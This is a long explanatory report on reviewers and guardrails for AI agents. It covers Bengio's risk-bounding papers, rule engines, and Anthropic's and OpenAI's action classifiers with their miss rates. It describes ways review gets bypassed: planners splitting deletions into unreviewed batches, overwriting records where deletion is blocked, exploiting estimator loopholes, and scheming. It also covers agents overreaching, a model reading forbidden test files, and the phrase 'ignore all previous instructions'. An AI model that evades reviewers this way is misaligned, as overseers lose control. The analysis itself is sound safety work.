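The 2024 paper tests these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. There are 1,024 possible lists, few enough for a computer to calculate every posterior weight exactly. The agent prefers arms that it expects to pay well, but the machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a limit. The designers made reward and safety conflict to imitate a business that increases its profits by reducing safety.

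Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting. Averaging over the hypotheses prevented every explosion when the risk threshold was low, but explosions were frequent at higher thresholds. The shortlist guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so the agent survived but earned little. When α was close to one, it rejected few actions and many games ended in explosions. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging over the hypotheses, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The method based on the largest product was about as restrictive as a shortlist with a low α.

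The experiment shows that an operator can increase safety through caution, but it doesn't show that the cautious estimates give a better trade-off than averaging with a lower threshold. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

Even a guardrail that used the true hypothesis often let the agent die if it allowed a 10% risk per action. Over 25 actions at that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. Similarly, in office work, a planner that takes 100 actions, each with a 1% risk of harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once, even though a guardrail with a 5% threshold would approve every action.

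### Whether a predictor could still acquire goals

Even when goals are left out of the training, it might by chance produce a network that pursues one and gives false estimates to achieve it. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of such an accident in the 2026 paper. They group all possible predictors by their training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R.

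Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many questions, or by a very large amount, which a random network would hardly ever do. They expect C to be small because training does not reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be one in a million. Those figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues give no measured values for a real network. The theorem assumes that C is limited. The main reason to believe that assumption is consequence-invariance, which they concede is hard to test from a network's behavior.

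A related objection is that a network's answers may not match what it has computed internally. Bengio and colleagues reply that a second component, the Explainer, must state its reasons in sentences, and that the Predictor assigns each sentence a probability that feeds into the final answer. A false rationale would tend to produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. They accept that the sentences might omit some of the network's knowledge, but argue that using this knowledge to cause serious harm would still require a long series of coordinated errors, which they consider very unlikely.

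None of this would protect the warranties. One honest underestimate is enough to lose the records, and the 2026 paper explicitly excludes honest mistakes from its guarantee. The paper gives a reason to think that the reviewer won't side with the planner on purpose, but that doesn't settle whether the two overlook the same dangers.

### What the predictor may still share with the planner

The cautious estimate accounts only for hypotheses that the reviewer considers. If the reviewer never considers a December program, the other two hypotheses have weights of 93.5% and 6.5%. The average estimate is then 0.35% and the cautious one 4%, so the reviewer approves the deletion under either. Both papers assume that the true hypothesis is available. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by allowing hypotheses of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code,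 which can express every known scientific model.

That shows the right hypothesis is in the list, but a working reviewer still has to find it. The Explainer, itself a learned model, generates a small sample of possible explanations for each question. If it was trained on the same kind of material as the planner, it may also miss the possibility of yearly jobs. The 2024 paper suggests a way to make the search easier. The reviewer may need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, rather than a complete theory of the world. For example, "Something reads these once a year" would be enough to block the deletion.

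Someone must also define harm. If the retailer defines it as an interruption to a running program, deleting the records in November doesn't count as harm, because the December program isn't running yet. A planner and a reviewer that share this definition will both make this mistake, however different their networks are. Bengio and colleagues would have the reviewer treat the definition as uncertain too and give weight to several readings of it. A cautious estimate could then use a reading that counts a customer's lost warranty as harm. Turning a written definition into something a computer can calculate with is still on their list of open problems.

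Harm may also differ from what the company records as harm. As long as every lost warranty produces a complaint on file, the data fit the hypotheses "harm is a lost warranty" and "harm is a complaint on file" equally well. A planner could then reduce recorded harm by making complaints harder to submit. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, the shortlist will very probably contain both hypotheses until the records first become wrong. If the true hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

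Another difficulty is that a computer can weigh 1,024 lists exactly but not every theory of how a company works. LawZero therefore intends to train a neural network to approximate the result. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that with more computing power, the network's estimates can come closer to the exact ones without any new data, so safety might improve as AI grows more powerful. But even an exact calculation depends on the data, and with the log in the example it would still give the December program a weight of 3.75%.

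An approximation also has errors, and a planner may find them. Bengio asks how anyone could be sure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. According to the accuracy argument in the 2026 paper, confident errors become rare among the questions that the system typically receives, but a planner trained on the estimator's verdicts could end up proposing mostly plans that the estimator gets wrong. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and refusal when uncertainty is high, but their guarantee excludes deliberately misleading questions and planted instructions. LawZero expects an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" to have little effect, because the system would register it only as something that somebody wrote, though LawZero adds that this needs more study.

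Finally, the Predictor and the planner might start from the same model. The 2026 paper specifies that developers should not start the Predictor from an existing language model, but it allows experiments that do so as a cheaper way to test whether the new training helps. Practical plans may rely more on existing models. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio told The Guardian at the launch that open-source models would be used to train LawZero's system. If a product starts from the same open model as an operator's planner, it may inherit gaps that no change in training objective will fill.

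A network built from scratch would avoid a common base model, but it would still learn from much of the same human writing. Sorting claims from facts helps when reliable measurements contradict a popular belief. It helps less when nobody has measured the matter and nearly every source repeats the same advice. The sorting can also introduce errors, and Bengio and colleagues describe what it must achieve without giving a finished method. If a language model does the sorting, the Predictor could end up treating that model's misunderstandings as facts. The same cases can also be hard for two systems that share nothing, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs.

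### LawZero's progress

So far the case for Scientist AI is mostly theoretical. LawZero's *Research* page presents three papers: an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, a non-technical overview of Scientist AI, and an earlier paper on the risks of AI agents. None tests a working guardrail. The exploding bandit appears to be the closest to such a test, but it did not use a neural network to estimate the risk.

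The organisation is growing quickly. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported in July that it had roughly 40 employees and had not decided on a final product. It first aimed to build a guardrail to attach to existing models, perhaps in partnership with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million to help pay for researchers, computing equipment and an office in Berlin. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic magazine article from November 2026, the first demonstration of working products will come in 2027.

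Bengio also said at the launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. This requirement makes the project expensive. It may be too strict for reviews that depend on a single fact, such as the December job, where a fixed rule might be enough.

### Fixed rules

A rule engine is a program that compares each proposed action with a list of written conditions. One condition might be that no agent may permanently delete a record that a scheduled program reads. The engine shares no training data or base model with the planner, it gives the same answer every time, and a well-written explanation can't change its answer. If its information is right, it catches all the dangers that its rules describe correctly and no others.

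The results depend on details that are easy to get wrong. These four rules all seem reasonable for the retailer, but they treat the November deletion differently.

| Rule | What happens in November |
|---|---|
| Block deletion of records that a program has read in the past 12 months | The rule approves the deletion, because the log shows no reads |
| Block deletion unless the access log covers at least 13 months | The rule blocks it, because the log covers only eleven |
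| Block deletion of records needed by any program in the job calendar | The rule blocks it if someone entered the warranty job |
| Move records to an archive for 13 months before deleting them | The December program may fail, but staff can restore the records |

The first rule shares no learned component with the planner but still makes the same mistake, because it relies on the same incomplete log. The second also uses that log, but it checks whether the log covers enough time to support the conclusion. The last rule doesn't have to detect the danger, because it makes the mistake reversible, which is often easier than predicting it.

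A planner can also get around a rule about a particular command by reaching the same result another way. A rule that blocks the delete command may not stop a planner from overwriting the records with blanks or setting their storage period to zero days. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, since a planner whose first attempt fails may try another way to finish the task. A rule about the result, such as "the same records must be readable afterwards", covers more of these routes than a rule about one command.

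A rule engine adds most to an AI reviewer when it catches dangers that the reviewer misses. Suppose the planner misses 100 dangers, the AI reviewer catches 50 of them, and the rules cover 40. Together they catch 90 if the rules cover only dangers that the reviewer misses, but still 50 if the rules cover only dangers that it already catches. The retailer should therefore write rules for the kinds of mistakes that its AI systems have made.

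### Formal checks

A formal check goes further than matching an action against a list, because it proves that a stated property holds in every case a mathematical model allows. Bengio and colleagues adopt a 2024 framework by Dalrymple and colleagues that divides such a check into a world model, a safety specification that defines which states are unacceptable, and a verifier that determines whether an action could violate the specification. For the retailer, the world model could be a list of programs with the records each one reads. The specification could be that every program finds its records, and the verifier would check this for each program on the list.

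If the verifier approves the deletion, the retailer knows for certain that no listed program needs the records. But if the warranty program runs from an employee's own computer and isn't on the list, customers lose their warranties even though the proof is correct. The possible error has moved from the verifier to the world model, where people can at least inspect it. Making the world model is the hard part, and nobody has a complete one for the side effects of an agent's work across a whole company.

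Some formal methods can handle chance. In probabilistic shielding, a program calculates the risk that an action breaks a safety requirement, using a known model of how actions change the world, and removes the actions that are too risky from the agent's choices. Bengio and colleagues distinguish their guardrail from this method because theirs doesn't require the true model to be known and uses many weighted hypotheses instead. Scientist AI therefore suits dangers that nobody has modelled, while shielding gives more certain risk estimates where the model is reliable, as it might be for a payment system with a few permitted operations.

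Formal checks and rules can inherit errors from the people and systems that supply them. A mistake in the specification that Knight and Leveson gave their students could have made all 27 programs produce the same wrong answer. Similarly, a storage manager who told the planner to delete whatever is unused may write a rule that approves deleting whatever is unused. If the retailer has the planner's model write the rules, or lets it label the records they apply to, the planner's misunderstandings can affect a check that contains no AI. For example, if the planner labels the warranty records "old test data", a rule that protects only customer data will not prevent their deletion.

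## What the reviewer is shown: two systems in daily use

A planner's misunderstanding can mislead a fixed rule through a wrong label, or an AI reviewer through a well-written explanation. Suppose the retailer's planner sends its reviewer a single paragraph saying that no program has opened the 40,000 records in eleven months, so they are unused and deleting them will save money. The reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from the premise, but it can't learn about the December job from the paragraph, because the planner didn't know about the job.

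### Two situations, one description

Planners at two retailers could write this same paragraph even if nothing uses the records at the first retailer and a program reads them every December at the second. A reviewer that sees only the paragraph receives the same input from both, so it can't reliably block the harmful deletion and approve the harmless one. Even if its verdicts vary at random, it blocks both equally often. In cases like these, the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate, so a reviewer that stops 90% of the harmful deletions also stops 90% of the harmless ones that look identical.

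Using a better model, or one from another developer, can't remove this limit. A reviewer that knows some programs run once a year might be more suspicious, but it would be just as suspicious at the first retailer.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers on 102 pairs of coding tasks. In the dangerous task of each pair, a user asks a coding agent to run a project tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. The harmless twin has the same request and command, and only the code inside the tool differs. TS-Guard, a model that judges agents' actions from the request and the conversation, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the harmless twins. A stricter reviewer that read the whole conversation stopped more of the harm, but it also blocked 61.8% of the twins.

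Anyone designing an AI reviewer therefore has to decide what the reviewer reads as well as which model it runs on. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents with a built-in AI reviewer, but they have made different choices.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic released auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A second Claude model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews most other actions, such as operating system commands and requests to websites. The classifier first quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews it again and reasons at length before deciding.

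The classifier reads the user's messages and the planner's actions. Software first removes the planner's explanations and the output of its tools. Anthropic did this so that the planner could not argue the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. Tool output can also contain text from strangers, such as instructions on a web page.

A test supported leaving out the planner's messages and the tool results. When Anthropic added them, the classifier did worse on a set of real actions in which Claude had gone too far. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the planner's framing less influence. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangers, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. It accepts the drawback that if the user never mentioned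 a particular job number, the classifier can't tell whether the planner looked it up or invented it.

The published error rates come from two sets of actions Claude took in employees' sessions, one of 10,000 ordinary actions and one of 52 overreaching actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards.

| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 overreaching actions) |
|---|---|---|
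| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look spares users about 810 false alarms in every 10,000 actions, but it also misses about ten more of every 100 dangerous actions. The trade may be sensible, since developers would probably switch off a reviewer that interrupted them 850 times, but it shows how much of a miss rate can come from trying not to annoy people.

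Auto mode's 17% miss rate is unusually close to the figure an operator needs. Claude actually tried to take those 52 actions, so the planner had already failed to recognise the problem. But 52 is a small sample, and by a standard calculation the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the quick check. And the set can include only problems that somebody noticed, so a mistake like the warranty deletion would be left out until someone discovered it.

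In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the software, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier identifies this as destructive but treats the user's words as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

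### What a check on consent can and cannot stop

Auto mode would probably block the retailer's deletion at first. Its current default rules block the deletion of stored data that Claude didn't create in the session and the user didn't name, and the manager asked only for lower storage costs. The manager would then ask the planner about the records, hear that nothing has used them for eleven months, and tell it to delete them permanently. That instruction can lift the block because it names the action and its target. The warranties would be lost because the manager consented relying on the planner's mistake, even though the classifier worked as Anthropic designed it to.

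Auto mode also does worst when requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits, such as how much to delete, were not. These led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. Of the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier approved 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Auto mode did worst on requests to clear away old material, where it let through 92.9% of overreaching actions, because agents that lacked the expected command often got the same result by editing a file.

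Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so they don't regard their result as contradicting the 17%. But the gap between the two figures means auto mode has no single miss rate, so an operator can't just copy one from Anthropic's report. Auto mode is likely to miss more at a company whose staff write "tidy this up" than at one whose staff name the files.

Anthropic has changed auto mode since these tests. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. By late November, it was the starting mode for ordinary terminal sessions on every plan, and the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's product documentation. The 17% figure is for the original classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

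The planner and reviewer can even be the same model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, lists Sonnet 4.6 as one of two models that could do the planning, so anyone who chose it had Sonnet 4.6 as both planner and reviewer. In the current version, if Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the classifier generally falls back to the session's model, which is the planner. Users can also choose the classifier's model, and Anthropic's example is another Claude model.

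### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can edit the project but cannot use the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. A person used to decide on each request to act outside it, but since April 2026 users have been able to hand that decision to Auto-review, a second Codex agent with its own instructions.

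Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer is separate because of the main agent's incentives. OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Separating the jobs may well remove some of the pressure, but the reviewer was still an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting.

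Auto-review reads more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically sees the user's messages, the planner's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their output, and the proposed action. It does not see the planner's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

In the retailer's case, the reviewer might see the access log's output and notice that it begins in January, which Anthropic's classifier could not do. The drawback is that the reviewer would also read the planner's statement that the records are unused. The reviewer could settle whether they are used by searching for programs that need them, but an operator can't count on it to do so.

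Auto-review blocked 90.3% of artificial test cases of overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many cases there were. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved. The paper also describes a typical batch of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

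An approval rate of about 99% means that the reviewer rarely blocks an action. It doesn't measure how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful, because nobody checked them against anything except the habits of users, who approve nearly everything. The 90.3% is also not comparable with Anthropic's 83%, because OpenAI's cases were artificial and Anthropic's came from real sessions with a different planner.

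OpenAI says that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model hides its aims while working towards them. A scheming planner could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no reviewer checks its actions. Trębacz and colleagues recommend other methods for that risk, including monitoring the planner's reasoning.

These figures may also be out of date. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) announced that Codex would drop GPT-5.4 on 31 August for users who sign in through ChatGPT, so Auto-review presumably runs on a newer model for them. Anthropic says OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July.

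### What each pair has in common

The table sets out what planner and reviewer share in each product, in the most recent version that its developer describes.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Task and instructions | Separate | Separate |
| Developer | Shared (Anthropic) | Shared (OpenAI) |
| Model | Both from the Claude family, sometimes the same model | Reviewer on GPT-5.4 at launch, from the same developer's line |
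| User's messages | Shared | Shared |
| Planner's explanations | The reviewer does not see them | The reviewer sees visible updates, but no hidden reasoning |
| Tool output | The reviewer sees almost none | The reviewer sees relevant output |
| Reviewer's own research | A few automatic checks by the software | Possible but rare |
| Actions without review | Reading, and most edits inside the project | Everything that the sandbox permits |

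Both reviewers are separate from the planner in one sense, because each starts from its own instructions and judges an action it didn't propose. That should avoid much of the leniency Khullar and colleagues found when models judge actions in the conversation that produced them. Both also stop a planner from trying indefinitely. Auto mode hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in its last fifty reviews.

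Even so, if each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 17% chance of approval, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts was approved. The real figure is probably lower, since a reviewer that has refused an action once is likely to refuse a similar one.

Neither company reports testing another developer's reviewer on its planner's actions. Anthropic published results for both auto mode and Auto-review on planted instructions, but each reviewer checked a planner from its own developer. These reports therefore can't show how many of the planner's mistakes the reviewer misses as a result of their shared training. Anthropic did test people on the same commands as its reviewer.

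### A reviewer that shares no model

In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic showed each tester one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary approval request partway through a session. Auto mode judged the same commands. The published totals are enough to calculate how much the testers' misses overlap with auto mode's.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
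| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode caught (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. The testers did worse on the commands Claude missed even though people share no base model, training data or developer with Claude.

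The correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's was 0.09, but it could not have exceeded 0.14, because the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%. If the testers had reviewed the commands auto mode approved, they would have stopped one in twenty of the dangerous ones. Auto mode would have stopped 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that the testers approved, or 88%.

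Some commands probably look harmless to everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model predicts. Fatigue is a less convincing explanation for the overlap. The testers did get worse as a session went on, but even early on they caught only about 17% of the commands. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout, so tiredness alone would not make people miss the same commands as the classifier.

The study has serious limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and used it to justify a new default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving. Each saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell whether those who missed it were careless or the command looked safe, and the 5% figure is based on only six catches. The commands were also planted, whereas an operator needs to know about mistakes the planner makes on its own. A rested engineer who knows the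 system would surely catch more than these testers did, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Data from ordinary use weakly support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to how risky the work was, and a model graded the harm.

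### Showing the reviewer what an action does

If people and models both misjudge a command from its text, another reviewer reading the same text may add little. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, instead runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records its effects, such as which files it changed. A language model then reads a short report of those effects and decides whether to approve the command. If it approves, the software keeps the changes. Otherwise, the software restores the earlier state and sends the planner the reason for the refusal.

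They kept the reviewing model the same and varied what it read.

| What the reviewer read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The whole conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The whole conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

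Showing the reviewer predicted effects reduced harm as much as showing it observed effects, but only because it remained suspicious of everything, whereas with observed effects it could tell the dangerous tasks from their twins. The last two rows also fit Anthropic's experience with the planner's messages. Once the reviewer knew what the command did, reading the conversation as well seems to have made it more lenient, although the difference is only seven tasks in 102 and each task was run only once.

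Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode with a planner from the Chinese developer Z.ai and an OpenAI model as the classifier. With auto mode's usual input, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier, with the same reviewing model, the figure fell to 6.9%. The planner and reviewer came from different developers in both runs, so using different developers was not enough to prevent the harm, and giving the reviewer better evidence prevented most of it. These rates don't apply to auto mode with Claude models, and Wu and colleagues designed the tasks so that the text of a command would not reveal the danger. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the same replacement reduced harm only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

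The reviewer's skill still matters when it has evidence. With a weaker model as reviewer, the report of effects cut blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm did not fall and may have risen, from 25.5% to 33.3%. It also matters who receives the evidence. An earlier system, YoloFS, shows the planner a summary of file changes after each command and relies on the planner to undo any damage. The planner undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the 102 still ended in harm. Caper's lower rate of 7.8% may be due to its separate reviewer, to its checking before changes take effect, or to both.

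Anthropic has begun to give its own classifier selected facts. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether any exists and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private. After Anthropic added information of this kind, the classifier's miss rate on deliberately difficult cases from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

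This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that tool output made the classifier worse. The planner decides which tools to run and what to look up, so a full record of tool output reflects what the planner thought important. In the newer checks, ordinary software collects a fact relevant to the danger, whatever the planner believes. An operator can add to these checks by having its own program attach notes for the classifier to the planner's tool results. The retailer could use such a note to list which scheduled programs read a table, provided the planner can't alter the schedule.

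The same reasoning applies to a panel of reviewers. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* found that, in payment approval, reviewers who read different records contribute more than reviewers who all read the same one.

But a trial run would not have saved the warranties. In a sealed copy of the retailer's system, the deletion would remove 40,000 records in November and every program would keep working, with no harm appearing until December. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their report describes a single run and that some effects depend on time. Even a reviewer who sees every effect of an action may not know which effects are acceptable.

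### What only a specification can supply

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that without an outside statement of what the work is for, a reviewer can only compare the work with itself, which Zietsman calls circular. He holds that using a different model as the reviewer makes shared errors less likely, but that the circularity ends only with a specification that a computer can run, with examples of what must happen in a given situation.

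Zietsman tested the idea on short programs, each with one planted error. Claude found all five textbook errors in every run, so it needed no specification for those. Errors that broke the conventions of a particular trade were harder to find. In his first attempt, comments in the programs stated the conventions, so Claude could simply compare the code with them. After he made the comments neutral, Claude missed an error in the calculation of interest rates in all five runs. Each time it raised a different concern and declared the method correct.

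He then gave five more programs to four reviewers, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, running each one five times per program. Amazon's reviewer used a Claude model, so the panel was less varied than it looks. In one program, someone had swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Google's model caught the swap every time. The other three never did, and Claude confidently stated that the swapped figures were the official rule. Using a different developer's model clearly helped there. But in all 20 runs, the four reviewers missed a rule about which medical codes may serve as a main diagnosis. Tests written from the rules caught every error.

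As Zietsman says, the comparison favours the specifications because he knew where the errors were and wrote the tests to find them. In real work, nobody knows in advance which test will matter. A rule that exists only inside one company, such as the retailer's need for its warranty records, would be harder for AI reviewers because no model can have learned it from public text. Zietsman points out that a public experiment can't include such a rule.

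In the experiment, Google's program was supposed to work without the specification files, but it found them on the same computer and read them before answering. Zietsman had to block its access to the files and repeat the test. In daily use, an operator would want its reviewer to find and read such files.

Stating the limits of a task also helps the planner. In the main experiment of *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never overreached when the request stated what the user had consented to. Without that statement, it overreached in 17.1% of the same scenarios, and agents running on other models showed similar increases. In one example from the paper, four coding agents received the same request to tidy up a project, and three deleted the same old settings file. The four included products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a reviewer from a rival company might well have thought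 the deletion reasonable too.

Like a fixed rule, a specification can be wrong or omit something nobody thought to mention. At the retailer, one sentence would be enough, stating that every customer with a valid warranty must still have one after the December run. The storage team is unlikely to write it, because they don't know the run exists. Someone who handles warranty claims would have to write it before anyone proposes a deletion.

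## Who trains, pays for and can overrule the reviewer

Suppose someone in warranty claims writes that sentence, and the retailer also gives its reviewer the job calendar. The reviewer can now judge the deletion properly. But the storage team still runs the reviewer and, if it wants the deletion, can get it without interfering with the reviewer's judgement.

### One estimate, two thresholds

The operator usually sets the risk threshold above which the reviewer blocks a plan. Suppose the calendar lists the warranty job as due for retirement, and the reviewer estimates a 3% chance that deleting it will do harm. With the same analysis and the same estimate, the reviewer blocks the plan if the threshold is 1% and approves it if the threshold is 5%.

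Either threshold can look reasonable, and one way to choose between them is to find the risk at which the expected loss equals the saving. If the deletion saves $4,000 and lost warranties would cost the retailer $400,000, the break-even risk is 4,000/400,000, or 1%. At a 3% risk, the expected loss is $12,000, three times the saving.

The storage team may calculate the break-even risk differently. If only a fifth of the loss would come out of its budget, because other departments handle the complaints and lawsuits, its break-even risk is $4,000/$80,000, or 5%. At a 3% risk, the team expects to lose $2,400 and save $4,000. It can therefore arrive at the higher threshold without falsifying anything. If 200 plans a year each carry a 3% risk and the estimates are accurate, that threshold would let through about six harmful plans a year.

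### Other ways to weaken a sound review

An operator can also change the question the reviewer answers. If the storage team tells the reviewer to consider only harm within the next seven days, the reviewer can truthfully answer in late November that the risk is close to zero.

The planner can choose which proposals the reviewer sees. Suppose a retailer requires review only for deletions of more than 10,000 records. A planner could delete 40,000 records in five batches of 8,000 without any review. If a reviewer sees only 60 of every 100 problems the planner misses, and catches half of those, it catches about 30.

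Even when a reviewer sees everything, the operator decides which of its findings reach a person. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic monitors its own research and engineering agents, about 30,000 of which work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, and in August 2026 it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to people. Whoever designs the ranking that selects those transcripts therefore largely determines what Anthropic's staff find out, though the figures don't show whether the ranking is good.

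A company can also get lower risk estimates by replacing the reviewer, even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five reviewers put the risk of the same deletion at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. A retailer that tries all five and keeps the one that objects least has chosen the 1% estimate. In practice the change might take months, and the team would say that the old reviewer raised too many false alarms, which might be true.

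Finally, the operator can hide the reviewer's objections. If the storage team overrules an objection and deletes the record, nobody else will learn about it. A human auditor could resign or complain to the board, but an AI reviewer that starts each case in a fresh conversation has no record of being overruled the day before.

### What software verification keeps separate

Engineers who check critical software have rules against most of this. IEEE, an international association of engineers, defined three kinds of independence in an annex to the 2004 edition of its standard 1012 (IEEE, 2005), and Sion and April later adapted them to AI agents. The current edition is IEEE (2025).

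Technical independence requires reviewers who did not develop the software and who form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use their own test tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they must first test it for flaws that could hide errors in the software.

Managerial independence puts a separate organisation in charge of the checking. That organisation chooses which parts to examine, how and when to examine them, and which problems to pursue. It reports its findings to the developers and the project's management at the same time, and the developers cannot demand to approve them first. Financial independence means that someone other than the developers controls the budget, so that nobody can cut the review's funding when a project runs late.

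The annex describes five common arrangements and grades each one.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the company managing the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | An outside organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
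| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, at the same meetings as the developers | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical form of independent review where an error could kill people. If a company used its own model to review its own agents, the review would be internal at best.

Under these rules, the storage team could no longer choose what the reviewer sees, write the reviewer's instructions or hold back its findings. But the definitions don't give the reviewers a veto. Management hears the objection and may still go ahead, so the retailer would also need a rule about who may overrule a block and for what reasons.

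The rule on shared tools applies closely to AI reviewers. An operator that builds its reviewer on the planner's base model is sharing a tool that could hide the errors the reviewer is looking for, so the operator ought to test for that first. IEEE exempts off-the-shelf tools with an extensive history of use, but developers replace language models so quickly that few could qualify.

A real organisation can have one of the three kinds of independence and lack another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director and not to the Space Shuttle programme. This gave the office managerial independence, but it was not financially independent because part of its money for this work came from the programme.

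### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The benefit of such separations is hard to measure in software. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured it for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay a private auditor every year and file the auditor's report with the state regulator.

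A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors skipped some of the measurements. Plants could also shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors get work.

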